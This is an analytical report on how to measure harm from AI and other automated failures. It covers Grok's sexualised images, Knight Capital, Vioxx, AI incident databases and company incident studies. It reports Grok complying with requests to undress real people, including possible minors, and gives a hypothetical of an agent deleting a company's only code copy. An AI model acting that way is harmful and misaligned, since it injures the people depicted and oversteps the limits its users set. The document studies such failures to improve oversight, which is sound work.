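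If the harm done before a fix is measured as a share of all the harm that actually occurred, a perfect fix gets the worst possible score, 100 per cent, because no harm follows it. A developer could therefore lower its share by repairing less. A useless fix on day 30 scores about the same as a good one on day 3. The bank's 75 per cent has the same flaw, since it would have been 100 per cent if the error had not returned in June.

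The share of no-fix harm does not have this problem, but it measures only speed, so it is the same for all three fixes made on day 30. Analysts should therefore publish it with the amounts of harm done before the fix and avoided by it. In the main example, 3,000 harms occurred before the developer's fix, or 8 per cent of those expected in a year without it, and the fix avoided 30,150.

Only the first of these figures describes what happened. The other two depend on a guess about what would have happened without a fix, and on the length of the period considered. For example, over two years, the same 3,000 harms are 4 per cent of the total expected without a fix.

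### Steady, front-loaded, delayed and immediate harm

The example assumed a steady rate of harm. Many public chatbot failures do most of their harm early, because people share a striking failure, others try it, and then interest fades. An AI agent that deletes a company's only copy of its code does all the harm at once.

| Pattern of harm without a fix | Share of the year's harm done by day 3 | Share done by day 30 |
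|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.8% | 8% |
| Front-loaded, halving every week | 26% | 95% |
| Immediate and irreversible | 100% | 100% |

A developer that always takes 30 days to fix a failure therefore prevents most of the harm from steady failures but almost none from viral ones. Only prevention or a limit on exposure reduces immediate harm.

When harm is delayed, the analyst should assign each injury to the day of the AI output that caused it. Suppose a health chatbot recommends a supplement that injures people 180 days after they start taking it, and the developer corrects the advice on day 30. Nobody has been hurt by then, so counting injuries by the date they occur would put the harm before the fix at zero. But people who started taking the supplement in those 30 days may be injured between days 180 and 210, and the analyst should count those injuries as pre-fix harm.

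### Grok's sexualised images

Around New Year 2026, X users asked Grok's public account to edit photographs of people to undress them or put them in bikinis, and the account posted the results publicly. Requests surged on 31 December, when Elon Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini.

Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in the *New York Times* analysis *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, got the number of images Grok posted from an analytics company. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images from 31 December to 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. They used one AI model to find women and another to find sexual content in 525,000 of the images, and checked a selection by hand.

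The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit, classed 12,995 images in a random sample of 20,000 as sexualised, including 101 that probably showed children. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces these results. The researcher Genevieve Oh analysed a single day's images for Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026).

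| Estimate | Period | What it counts | Total | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 1.8 million (41% of 4.4 million) | 200,000 |
| CCDH | 11 days from 29 December | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 3.0 million (65% of 4.6 million) | 273,000 |
| Oh | 24 hours in early January | Sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images | 6,700 an hour | 161,000 |

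The daily figures differ by a factor of 1.7, which is good agreement for three separate methods. Sampling error explains almost none of the difference, since it changes CCDH's total by only about 30,000 images either way. Definitions matter more, because CCDH included men and children and counted swimwear as revealing clothing, while the *Times* aimed for a conservative figure. CCDH's estimate of 23,338 images of children is less precise because it rests on 101 cases, and sampling error alone gives it a range of about 19,000 to 28,000.

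None of these totals counts non-consensual images, because a picture does not show whether the person in it consented. The OECD incident monitor entry *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) nevertheless calls all 3 million images non-consensual. Many probably were, but CCDH did not measure how many.

The failure was already common before the surge. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a study for the research group AI Forensics, examined 20,000 Grok images from 25 December to 1 January and found people in minimal attire in 53 per cent. This share is close to the later ones, although definitions differ again, so the harm seems to have grown mainly because exposure rose fourteenfold. If 53 per cent also applied to the nine days before the surge, Grok made roughly 165,000 such images in those days. On these rough figures, a restriction on 30 December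 would have avoided more than 90 per cent of the harm up to 8 January.

X restricted image creation through the Grok account to paying users on 8 January (some reports say 9 January). DW reported that X announced on 14 January that the account would no longer edit real people into revealing clothing, even for subscribers. The first restriction came about eight days after the surge began, and the second came about 14 days after.

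By 13–14 January, the share of images showing minimal attire had fallen below 10 per cent, according to AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026). Dividing that by the earlier 53 per cent gives a residual ratio below 0.19 per image. The total number of such images fell by a larger proportion, because Grok was also making far fewer images overall. But neither restriction covered Grok's own app and website, where AI Forensics found that users could still create more explicit pictures than on X.

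The harm done before the first restriction, as a share of the harm there would have been with no fix, depends on how long the craze would have lasted. If Grok had kept making 200,000 sexualised images a day for a year, the 1.8 million made before the restriction would be 2.5 per cent of the total. If interest had halved every week from 9 January, they would be nearly half. The data are not enough to tell which is closer, so a fair report would give both figures.

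Grok still produced some sexualised images of real people after the restrictions. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, sampled about 2 million public Grok conversations between 19 February and 27 March. Grok had produced an image in 51,477 of them, and the researchers could still retrieve the images for 50,041. An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations in which a user had asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had complied. A human annotator confirmed 1,526 of these, or 3.05 per cent of the 50,041. Relying on the model alone would have given 5.3 per cent.

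In 57 of the confirmed cases, the user claimed to be the person in the picture. Leaving those out lowers the rate to 2.94 per cent, although wording is only a rough guide to consent. Fontana and colleagues used a much narrower definition than CCDH and have no comparable sample from before the restrictions, so the difference between CCDH's 65 per cent and this 3 per cent does not show that the restrictions removed 95 per cent of the problem.

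Published images can also keep doing harm after a developer stops new ones from being generated. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, 29 per cent of the images of children in CCDH's sample were still online on 15 January. Fortune (2026) reported that many victims had complained to X and received no answer. A count of images gives the same weight to one deleted within a minute as to one that stayed up for a month. Counting views or days online would better reflect the harm to victims, but would require data from X.

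### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was an American stockbroking firm whose software split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges. The software was ordinary automation rather than AI, but its failure is unusually well documented and shows how little time a fast system needs to do harm.

In late July 2012, a technician installed new code on seven of Knight Capital's eight order-routing servers but missed the eighth, which still held an old function that no longer recognised when an order was complete. When the market opened on 1 August, that server kept sending orders. According to the US securities regulator's account, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013), 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight lost over $460 million.

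The loss averaged about $10 million a minute, or $2.2 million for each of the 212 orders. The rate per minute is only an average because the loss came from the billions of dollars' worth of unwanted shares Knight had accumulated. Even so, at that rate Knight would have lost about $50 million if staff had stopped the system after five minutes, which would be an excellent response time for a chatbot.

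Knight had a chance to act before any harm occurred. Starting at 8.01 a.m., before the market opened at 9.30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error. Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed the messages as alerts. During the failure, staff tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. This made the problem worse, because the old function then started running on those servers too.

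The size of the loss is fairly certain. A week after the failure, *In Knight Capital fiasco, a flurry of rule changes* (Gandel, 2012) put it at $440 million, within 5 per cent of the later figure. Nobody could have predicted a loss that large from the firm's earlier record. A different trading error in October 2011 had cost Knight nearly $7.5 million, about a sixtieth as much.

The $460 million also excludes other traders' gains and losses. Knight's orders moved the prices of 37 stocks by more than 10 per cent, so some people paid too much and others got a bargain. Counting only the losses would overstate the net cost to the market, but subtracting the gains would hide the harm to those who lost money.

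### Vioxx and harm visible only in statistics

Everyone could see what had happened in the Knight case, but the harm from the painkiller rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, was harder to identify. Rofecoxib raised the risk of heart disease, but many people who never take it have heart attacks, so no doctor could tell which patients would have stayed well without the drug. US regulators authorised it in May 1999, and Merck withdrew it in September 2004.

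Graham, Campen and colleagues (2005), in *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death*, used the records of Kaiser Permanente, a large health provider in California, to estimate the harm done by the painkiller rofecoxib. They compared the painkillers taken by people with serious heart disease and by similar people without it. *Review of the cardiovascular safety of COXIBs compared to NSAIDS* reports that there were 8,143 cases, of which 27.1 per cent were fatal. The risk with rofecoxib was 1.59 times that with celecoxib, a similar drug.

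A risk ratio gives the excess share of cases among users:

*excess share = (risk ratio − 1) ÷ risk ratio*

At a ratio of 1.59, about 37 per cent of cases among rofecoxib users would not have occurred if those users had faced the same risk as celecoxib users. Graham and colleagues applied estimates of the extra risk to the drug's use across the United States, and calculated that there were 88,000 to 140,000 excess cases of serious heart disease while rofecoxib was on sale.

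The estimate of excess cases depends on who the drug's users are compared with. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib*, a 2026 study of British patients, compared current users with people who had stopped taking the drug. It found a ratio of 1.18, which means that only 15 per cent of users' cases were excess. Celecoxib may itself raise the risk of heart attacks, so it is not a neutral baseline either.

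Estimates of deaths vary by up to a factor of six, although estimates of cases are fairly close together. If 27.1 per cent of the excess cases were fatal, as in the Kaiser records, 24,000 to 38,000 people died. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* attributes an estimate of 40,000 to 60,000 deaths to Graham and colleagues, which requires a fatality rate of about 44 per cent. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* gives about 100,000 unnecessary heart attacks but only 10,000 deaths. Part of the difference is that Graham and colleagues also counted sudden cardiac deaths, which are fatal by definition.

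Earlier action would have prevented much of this harm. In February 2001, 21 months after rofecoxib was authorised, the US drug regulator prepared two reports on possible heart problems, according to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*. The drug stayed on sale for another 43 months. If sales had been steady, two-thirds of the harm, or roughly 59,000 to 94,000 cases, came after those reports.

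It is less clear how soon anyone could have been sure. In the British data, the ratio was 1.48 after two years on the market and 1.46 after three, but only the three-year figure was statistically significant, mainly because it drew on more cases. *The Tell-Tale Heart* found an earlier signal in admissions to two Boston hospitals, where heart attacks were unusually high by January 2000, eight months after rofecoxib's launch. The rise disappeared within a month of the drug's withdrawal. But this analysis was done in hindsight, like the test of alarm rules on vaccine reports.

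The same method works for an AI system that makes a common bad outcome slightly more common. Suppose a hiring tool assesses 50,000 qualified older applicants and rejects 30 per cent of them, while employers without the tool reject 20 per cent of similar people. The tool rejects 15,000 applicants, 5,000 more than would be expected without it. To calculate this excess, an analyst needs to know who the tool assessed and what happened to comparable people it did not assess, and incident reports contain neither.

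### How much of the harm to attribute to the AI system

The comparison with a world without the system is also needed when the victims are easy to identify. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists a $25.6 million financial scam that AI helped criminals commit. AI added nothing to the loss if the criminals would have succeeded without it, but it accounts for the whole sum if they would have failed, so an estimate may have to cover the entire range from zero to $25.6 million.

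People could make sexualised fakes before Grok, and Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*, argues that the problem on X goes well beyond Grok. Without Grok, some of its users might have turned to another tool. But Fontana and colleagues point out that they would have had to find the tool, upload a photograph, generate the image and publish it somewhere, whereas with Grok they only had to make one public post. Conger and colleagues note that Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for such material, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. It seems unlikely that users would have made millions of images in nine days with the older tools.

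Persistent users are the most likely to have gone elsewhere. In the February and March sample, nine people accounted for about a fifth of the confirmed cases. An analyst could report all the harm involving Grok, then separately estimate how much of it users would have caused by other means.

### Harms that cannot be added together

Financial losses, heart attacks and humiliating pictures have no natural common unit. An analyst can assign weights to them, but the choice of weights may determine the result.

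Suppose a company's assistant makes two kinds of error that, without fixes, would cause 1,000 wrong bills and 10 hospital admissions in a year. The company corrects the billing error after 100 wrong bills and the medical error after nine admissions. If one admission counts as much as 10 wrong bills, 17 per cent of the total harm that would have occurred without fixes happened before them. If it counts as much as 1,000 wrong bills, the figure is 83 per cent. Because the company would prefer the first weight and patients would prefer the second, the analyst should report each kind of harm separately.

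An average can mislead even within one kind of harm. The Grok totals count a fake picture of a celebrity with a legal team the same as one of a teenager whose classmates pass it around. Fontana and colleagues classed 22.7 per cent of the people targeted as private individuals, but that figure is rough because their model identified people's public roles correctly only 52 per cent of the time.

### Victims who never find out

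People whose photographs Grok altered may never see the results, so counting complaints can miss them. The harm formula can include them because checking a random sample of uses reveals failures whether or not anyone noticed them.

For example, a bank receives 40 complaints about an assistant that signed customers up for a paid service they hadn't requested. It then checks 2,000 randomly chosen conversations out of 200,000 and finds the error in 30. That suggests about 3,000 affected customers, so only about one in 75 complained.

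The bank still has to estimate what the other 2,960 customers lost. Customers with the largest charges may have been the most likely to complain, in which case using their average loss would overstate what everyone else lost. But people who complained could also cancel the service, while those who never noticed may still be paying for it months after the bank corrected the assistant.

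## What AI incident databases can and cannot time

Public incident databases are an obvious source of dates because they cover hundreds or thousands of failures and anyone can search them. Most entries start with a news report, so they exist only if someone noticed a harm and published something about it. This excludes victims who never learn they were harmed. Reporters also seldom know when a developer learned of a fault or repaired it, so these entries usually lack those dates.

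### From news report to entry

On 9 November 2026, the Japanese city of Toyooka began a passenger trial of a self-driving bus. At 11.31 that morning, the bus swerved to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a stone wall. The crash injured nobody, and the city suspended the service that day. The AI Incident Database used the city's notice as the source for Incident 1825, which its home page listed under 14 November.

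Anyone can submit such a source by entering its address, title, author, text and publication date, and can also propose a date for the incident. An editor then checks that the source describes a specific event that an AI system helped cause and that did harm or nearly did. If the database already covers the event, the editor adds the source to the existing entry as another report. Otherwise the editor opens a new numbered incident, writes a short description, and tags the system, its developer, its user and those it harmed. By May 2026 the database held 6,173 reports, its founder wrote in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026).

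Toyooka's notice gives the dates of release, onset and containment, which are all 9 November. The database entry has a field for only one of these, the incident date, so an analyst has to read the notice to find the other two.

Atherton and McGregor give editors an order of preference for the incident date. The first choice is the day of the harmful event, the earliest known harm in a long-running episode, or the first identifiable event in a series that forms one operation. If editors cannot establish that day, they may use the date of a lawsuit, complaint, recall or investigation, then the date of the first public report of the harm, and as a last resort the publication date of the main source.

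### The OECD monitor and MIT's tracker

Incident numbers in the AI Incident Database had reached 1828 by mid-November 2026. The OECD reported about 17,629 incidents and hazards in its own monitor in September 2026, roughly ten times as many. Hazards are events that could have led to harm, and including them is probably one reason the total is so much higher than the 9,218 incidents mentioned earlier. The monitor draws on a commercial feed of news articles and groups those about the same event. Each entry has a title, a date, a country, a summary and an AI-written explanation of why the event qualifies.

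The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) publishes a third catalogue, but it contains no new incidents. According to MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), language models read the reports in the AI Incident Database and classify them using five taxonomies, which cover cause and type of risk, among other things. Finding the same date in both catalogues therefore doesn't confirm it.

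| Date needed | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | MIT tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | No field | No field | Only whether the incident came before or after deployment |
| Onset of the failure mode | Date of one incident, or a substitute | One date per event | Taken from the AI Incident Database |
| First outside report | Publication date of the earliest attached report | Dates of the news articles | Taken from the AI Incident Database |
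| Developer awareness | No field | No field | No field |
| Containment or fix | Optional notes and responses | No field | No field |
| Verified fix | No field | No field | No field |

An analyst can sometimes look up a release date elsewhere, but needs to know which version failed. Atherton and McGregor warn that a product can change substantially while keeping its name, so a system in a 2022 entry may differ from the one sold under that name in 2026. The onset date also applies only to a single incident, and the same failure mode may have harmed someone earlier without making the news.

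The database has a place for fix dates but contains few of them. Its editors can record a company's response, such as suspending a system or correcting an output. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), which examined 962 incidents and their 4,743 reports, found "very few official responses recorded". Editors can also add notes on later developments, but Atherton and McGregor make these optional. A missing fix date therefore doesn't show whether anyone fixed the failure.

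### What the Reporting Lag view measures

The AI Incident Database has a page called Reporting Lag. The AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries* page defines the lag as the gap between an incident's date and the publication of its first report:

*reporting lag = publication date of the first report − incident date*

This lag is a reporting delay, measured from the failure to the published report, rather than a detection latency measured from release. If a chatbot is released in January, first gives a dangerous answer in June, and a newspaper reports it two days later, the lag is two days and excludes the five months before the failure. The lag also doesn't show when the developer found out, which could be before the article, because of it, or long afterwards.

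The rules for choosing an incident date also affect the lag. When an editor falls back on the date of the first public report, the lag is automatically zero. When the editor uses the date of a lawsuit, the lag runs only from the filing to the news about it. Editors need these substitute dates most for harms that began long ago in obscure circumstances, so some of the harms that took longest to surface can be recorded with very short lags.

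A fraud case from Taiwan shows how large the difference can be. Prosecutors indicted 57 people on 2 September 2026 over a romance scam that used voice-changing software and whose operators had started creating dating profiles in 2022. If an editor can date the first fraud, the recorded lag would be up to four years and eight months. Otherwise, the editor would use the indictment date, and the lag to a news story published that day would be zero.

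Some recorded dates look like substitutes of this kind. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the 148 incidents that the database added from May to July 2026. One of them, a four-year campaign in which someone used apparently AI-generated images to deceive a Welsh teenager, is dated 13 July 2026. Of the first 122 incidents listed, 119 have a date, and 14 of those dates are the first of a month, compared with about four expected by chance. Some of the 14 are probably events that the sources dated only to a month or year. Rounding back to the first of the month makes the lag about two weeks too long on average. Simple errors also occur. The entry for Google's failed earthquake warnings in Turkey is dated 3 February 2023, but the earthquake struck on 6 February.

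For other incidents, no single date would be right. Paeth and colleagues discuss Russian disinformation campaigns that used AI, which consist of many separate harms but keep changing and spreading across platforms and countries. Editors can open an entry for one fake video if there is enough reporting on it, but otherwise have to record the campaign as a whole. Crash investigations cause a similar problem when a regulator announces a group of accidents without the details needed to tell them apart. Paeth and colleagues distinguish facts that are unavailable to an editor, such as those in a company's private logs, from facts that are unattainable because the logs no longer exist. Mandatory reporting could supply only the first kind.

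### Press counts and California's crash records

Autonomous vehicles are a rare case where a press-based record can be checked against an official one. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues compared the monthly number of these collisions with that of autonomous-vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database. They used the same 75 incidents as for their delay curve, but the comparison covered only January 2019 to February 2025.

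The two series were only weakly correlated, at 0.123, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. Abraham and colleagues then shifted one series against the other by up to six months either way. The highest correlation was still only 0.199, with the database lagging the official record by two months, and none of the shifts gave a statistically significant result.

Slow media reporting is a doubtful explanation for the two-month shift, although the paper suggests that the shift is consistent with it. The paper's appendix indicates that the counts go by incident date, so a crash in March should count toward March even if the press reports it in May.

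Their second comparison sorted each month into one of six phases, from no known incidents through rapid growth to rare and well-controlled incidents. They applied the same rules to both records and measured the agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would occur by chance:

*kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) ≈ 0.062*

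A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. One reason for the low score is that the database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months compared, while the official record was never in the phase for months without incidents, so the two could not agree in those 46 months. They agreed in 13 of the other 39 months, compared with about eight expected by chance.

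The most telling difference between the database and the official record came when Cruise, a robotaxi company, suspended operations in October 2023 after one of its cars struck and dragged a pedestrian. In the official record, Cruise's collisions fell from between six and eight a month to nearly zero. In the database, the level of autonomous-vehicle incidents rose slightly over the following six months, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to a spike in press coverage. The rise was not statistically significant, but an analyst using only the database would have seen no sign that the suspension had nearly eliminated Cruise's crashes.

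### What 75 incidents cannot show

The study is good evidence against using press counts to follow monthly changes in crashes, but it does not prove that journalists choose crashes badly. A small sample would track the official record poorly even if the press picked crashes at random. Suppose California has an average of nine collisions a month, with a variance of 25, and a random 7 per cent reach the database at once. The expected correlation is:

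*√(0.07 × 25 ÷ (0.07 × 25 + 0.93 × 9)) ≈ 0.42*

With these invented but plausible figures, even perfectly fair and immediate press coverage would produce a match of only 0.42. The measured 0.123 has a 95 per cent interval of roughly −0.1 to 0.34 if the months are independent. Sparse data therefore explain much of the weak match, though probably not all of it.

The two records also cover different events. The official one contains collisions involving companies testing in California, whereas the 75 incidents include other states and Tesla's driver-assistance system. They also include a navigation app that directed drivers towards wildfires, and allegations that Tesla had misrepresented what its cars could do. The length of the comparison is also uncertain, because Abraham and colleagues give it as 85 months but the dates they state span only 74.

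The main limitation is that they compared monthly totals and did not match individual crashes to news stories. The result cannot show how long the press took to report a given crash, or what share of crashes it never reported. An analyst could find out by searching for the first news story about each crash in a random sample of the official reports.

### Deepfakes reported within a day

Abraham and colleagues also studied 296 deepfake incidents, with 1,114 reports, from March 2017 to September 2025. The one-day median delay for incidents after 2021 is the shortest in their study, and someone might well cite it as evidence that failures surface early.

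The data cover only deepfakes that someone recognised as fake and a publisher thought worth reporting. A false video of a president meets both conditions within hours. A fake that its audience never recognises is never recorded. A private victim's case may be recorded under the date of an arrest or a news story.

Fast reporting did not lead to a fix either. After adjusting for media attention and the popularity of deepfake software, Abraham and colleagues found that the risk rose in March 2022 and stayed above its earlier level for the remaining 43 months. Thousands of people had copied the software by then, and no company could recall it. A TikTok policy of August 2020 preceded a statistically significant drop in their risk score. But the database contained only about one deepfake incident every three to five months then, so very few cases support that result.

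Deepfakes also distort averages for the whole database. MIT finds that systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of reported incidents, after a steep rise since 2022. Suppose the press always reports deepfakes after one day and all other failures after 60. If deepfakes grow from 40 to 60 per cent of entries, the median delay falls from 60 days to one, even though the press reports nothing any faster.

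MIT reports that about half of all incidents in the database involve intentional harm. When a criminal uses a voice generator that works as its maker intended, the developer may have no fault to detect or repair. An analyst testing the claim about deployed AI failures should separate those cases from malfunctions before calculating any delay.

### Which way the biases push

AI incident databases can make detection look faster than it is because conspicuous failures are more likely to be recorded. People are more likely to notice a robotaxi in a flooded road than a slightly unfair credit score. The entry rules add to this effect, because Atherton and McGregor ask for a specific event with an identifiable harmed party. They classify a study that finds only a statistical disparity as an "issue" until someone can trace the disparity to actual events. The databases therefore tend to miss slow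 harms without known victims.

Another entry rule works against developers by excluding most faults that are caught before they can do harm. If a robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, the event usually doesn't qualify even as a near harm, because the built-in safeguard worked. A false legal citation that a lawyer catches in a private draft doesn't normally qualify either. A company could catch 95 out of 100 faults this way, and the database would contain at most the other five. The database is therefore poor evidence of whether faults are being detected early.

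Our World in Data points out that the dominance of English-language and international news reduces the number of entries, especially from places with little media coverage. This can make the measured lag too short or too long. The databases miss failures that only a local paper noticed, some of which may have taken years to surface, so the average lag could be too short. But if a local paper reports a failure after two days and the editor finds only a foreign article from day 60, the recorded lag will be 58 days too long.

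Searches for old cases can add sudden clusters of incidents to a database. Atherton describes noticing reports of AI-generated media around Kosovo's election and then searching older local press coverage. As a result, at least 15 of the 148 new incidents came from Kosovo, including a fake video from August 2025. A measure of the time until an incident entered the database would give about nine months or more for that video, however quickly the local press had covered it. The Reporting Lag view avoids this particular error by using the publication date.

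Backfilling still affects trends. In the same list of 119 dated incidents, 47 have dates before 2026, and the oldest is from January 2020. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that totals for past years keep changing. The truncation problem described earlier also causes part of any apparent speed-up.

Surges of attention make more failures visible and usually shorten the time to a first article. In *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024) found that reports about ChatGPT and other generative AI jumped in 2023, after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They attribute a dip in 2022 to limited data collection rather than fewer incidents. The database added 101 incidents from August to October 2025, according to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025), and 148 in the three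 months to July 2026. More searching explains part of that increase, and more harm may also have contributed.

The database can also contribute to a surge. Abraham and colleagues report that one of the database's blog posts called deepfake fraud "a default business model", and four days later the *Guardian* said a "study" had found fraud on an industrial scale. Such articles encourage journalists to look for more cases, which editors then add to the database.

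### What the builders say the data are for

Atherton and McGregor, who run the database, describe it as strongest as a map of documented events, public claims and institutional responses, and weakest as a complete statistical census. They tell researchers that an incident, its discovery, its publication and the response may be months or years apart. They do not present the database as a measure of how often AI fails, and they note that a lack of entries does not show that a sector or country has had no incidents.

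McGregor built the database so that companies could learn from each other's mistakes, as airlines do. A product team planning a hiring tool, for example, can search for earlier tools that went wrong, and exact dates matter little for that purpose. *From Incidents to Insights* proposes also using the database to study how companies, officials and the public react after a harm.

Abraham and colleagues, who include McGregor, argue that experts who know the industry can still extract timing from the entries. From their own reading of the reports, they identified three turning points for driverless cars in California: Waymo's first incident in 2016, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and its withdrawal in 2023. These are plausible, but they mark changes in the number of cars on the road rather than when anyone found a fault. The researchers also knew the history and had analysed the official figures in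 the same paper, so a fairer test would give the entries to experts who had not seen those figures.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* assesses only whether harm and exposure are each rising or falling. In its case study of chatbots and self-harm, estimated harm grew but use grew much faster, which suggests that harm per use fell. That conclusion holds only if the share of cases that become public did not fall sharply.

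Most of the missing dates for awareness and repair are in companies' own files. McGregor (2026) writes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that, after eight years, companies and governments have not contributed incidents as he had hoped. He blames legal liability, since people suing a company could obtain its written account of a harm and use it in court. Many companies collect user complaints and bug reports, which he considers underused.

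Until companies share more, the databases are most useful as lists of cases to investigate. In Incident 1823, for example, researchers at Weill Cornell Medicine in New York reportedly put patient data into AI tools without permission. The database has no field for when the institution found out, but the attached notice to patients gives the date as 6 September 2026.

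## What company postmortems and internal records show

Outsiders rarely see the company files that hold most of the missing dates, so they have to rely on studies by researchers with inside access and on the accounts that companies choose to publish.

### Microsoft's incident records

The best internal data come from Microsoft, which runs OpenAI's models for business customers. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compares hundreds of thousands of incidents in the company's generative AI services from June 2020 to February 2024 with an equal number from its other cloud services.

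| Measure | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents reported by people instead of monitors | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among incidents reported by monitors | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| Different monitors per 100 incidents that monitors reported | 25.9 | 74.4 |
| Mean time to mitigation, in an undisclosed unit | 1.12 | 0.65 |

Customers and engineers found a much larger share of the AI incidents without an alert. That suggests slower detection, since people usually take longer to notice a fault when no alert goes off. But the study gives no detection times, so we can't tell how much slower it was.

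People had to find a larger share of the faults in Microsoft's AI services than in its other services. The AI monitors also raised more false alarms, so a different alarm threshold would not have closed the gap. Chen and colleagues note that many of these monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of services, and that almost half of the AI services were still in development or preview. Part of the gap may therefore come from the services being new.

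AI incidents took 72 per cent longer to mitigate on average than other incidents. AI services had more incidents reported by people, which took longer to mitigate than those reported by monitors. This doesn't explain the whole difference, because AI incidents also took longer within each type of detection.

The true difference may be larger, because Chen and colleagues left out every incident that was still open, which removes some of the slowest cases. AI incidents became almost ten times as common after the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, so many of them were recent when the data ended. Engineers also tended to leave minor AI incidents open for a long time. If incidents in the other services were spread more evenly over the four years, leaving out open incidents shortened the AI average more than the average for those services.

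The paper omits the actual times because of company policy. The ratio of 1.12 to 0.65 is still usable, but outsiders can't tell whether a unit is an hour or a week, so they can't judge whether Microsoft responded quickly by any external standard.

Most of these incidents were ordinary service faults. In a smaller set of serious incidents, 14.5 per cent involved a model that appeared to work but returned bad output: 10.7 per cent were low-quality answers and 3.8 per cent were faults in the filters that block harmful content. These cases are the closest the study comes to measuring harmful behaviour by a model, and Chen and colleagues write that users often reported them.

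In the same set, engineers often ended incidents without repairing the fault. Of the serious incidents, 21.5 per cent were caused by errors in code, but only 7.6 per cent ended with a change to the code. Engineers more often improvised a workaround or returned to an earlier version. A further 19.7 per cent ended without any action, for example because the service retried a failed request.

The later Microsoft study covers 156 serious incidents between April and June 2025. A quarter of incidents took more than about 32 hours from onset to mitigation in April, and more than about 49 hours in May. Ranganathan and colleagues attribute the rise to manual repairs. In 75 of the 156 incidents, staff only watched. When a fault clears up by itself, its time to mitigation measures how long the fault lasted, so it should not count towards the company's response speed.

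Monitors found 61.7 per cent of the incidents in the first study and about 74 per cent in the second, but the difference could come entirely from the choice of incidents rather than from better detection. The second study covers only serious incidents in one service, most of which produced error codes that software can easily recognise.

### Failures that set off no alert

In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) collected 36 real incidents from court documents, regulators' files, academic papers, company postmortems and the press, and classed 19 of them (53 per cent) as silent, meaning that they triggered no automatic alert. The median time to detection was 72 hours for all 36 incidents and two hours for infrastructure failures. It was 720 hours for failures in a company's methods of testing its own system, although that figure comes from only five cases.

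The sample is too weak to show how common silent failures are. Sampling error alone means the true figure could be roughly 37 to 68 per cent, rather than 53, and the selection of cases is a bigger problem. A fault that sets off an alert and ends within minutes rarely leads to a lawsuit, so court records overrepresent failures that nobody caught. One of the sources is the public inquiry into Horizon, a British Post Office accounting system dating from 1999 whose errors led to more than 700 wrongful prosecutions. Horizon was not AI in the usual sense.

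Two of Bajaj's figures also conflict. The paper defines silent failures as those that people discover weeks to months later. It classes 19 of 36 incidents as silent, so the median detection time should be weeks, but it reports a median of three days. Bajaj must have classed at least one failure as silent even though someone found it within three days. A second engineer labelled 20 of the incidents by type of failure and agreed with Bajaj on all of them, but this does not support the detection times.

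*Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) uses a somewhat better sample, made up of 150 incidents in systems that combine several AI components, such as a search tool and a language model that writes answers from the search results. In 51 per cent of the incidents, the system passed all its health checks while giving wrong output. These silent failures took an average of 4.2 days to detect, compared with 12 minutes for crashes.

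In one case, a company's scheduled update changed the way its system indexed documents but not the way it processed questions. The search tool kept returning documents, most of them now irrelevant, and the language model kept turning them into fluent answers. This went on for nine days, until a user complained.

Paul and Nandy took 97 of their incidents from open-source projects and 53 from a few companies. They included an incident only if it had a documented cause and had either visibly affected users or alerted an engineer. Their sample therefore omits silent failures that nobody noticed, so the true average delay is probably longer than 4.2 days. Their share of silent failures is probably so close to Bajaj's by coincidence, since the two samples came from such different places.

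Automatic checks can catch some silent failures. In experiments on one test system, Paul and Nandy added checks on the quality of what each component passed to the next, and these caught 73 per cent of the silent failures that the researchers had introduced. The checks would probably catch a smaller share in real systems, which may fail in ways the researchers did not think of.

### Claude's faulty answers in 2025

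In August 2025, bugs in how Anthropic ran its Claude AI models began to give some users worse answers than usual. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a running log on its public status page, dates the first bug to 5 August. It affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, and its effects grew from 29 August until Anthropic fixed it on 4 September. A second bug affected some requests to two models from 26 August to 5 September.

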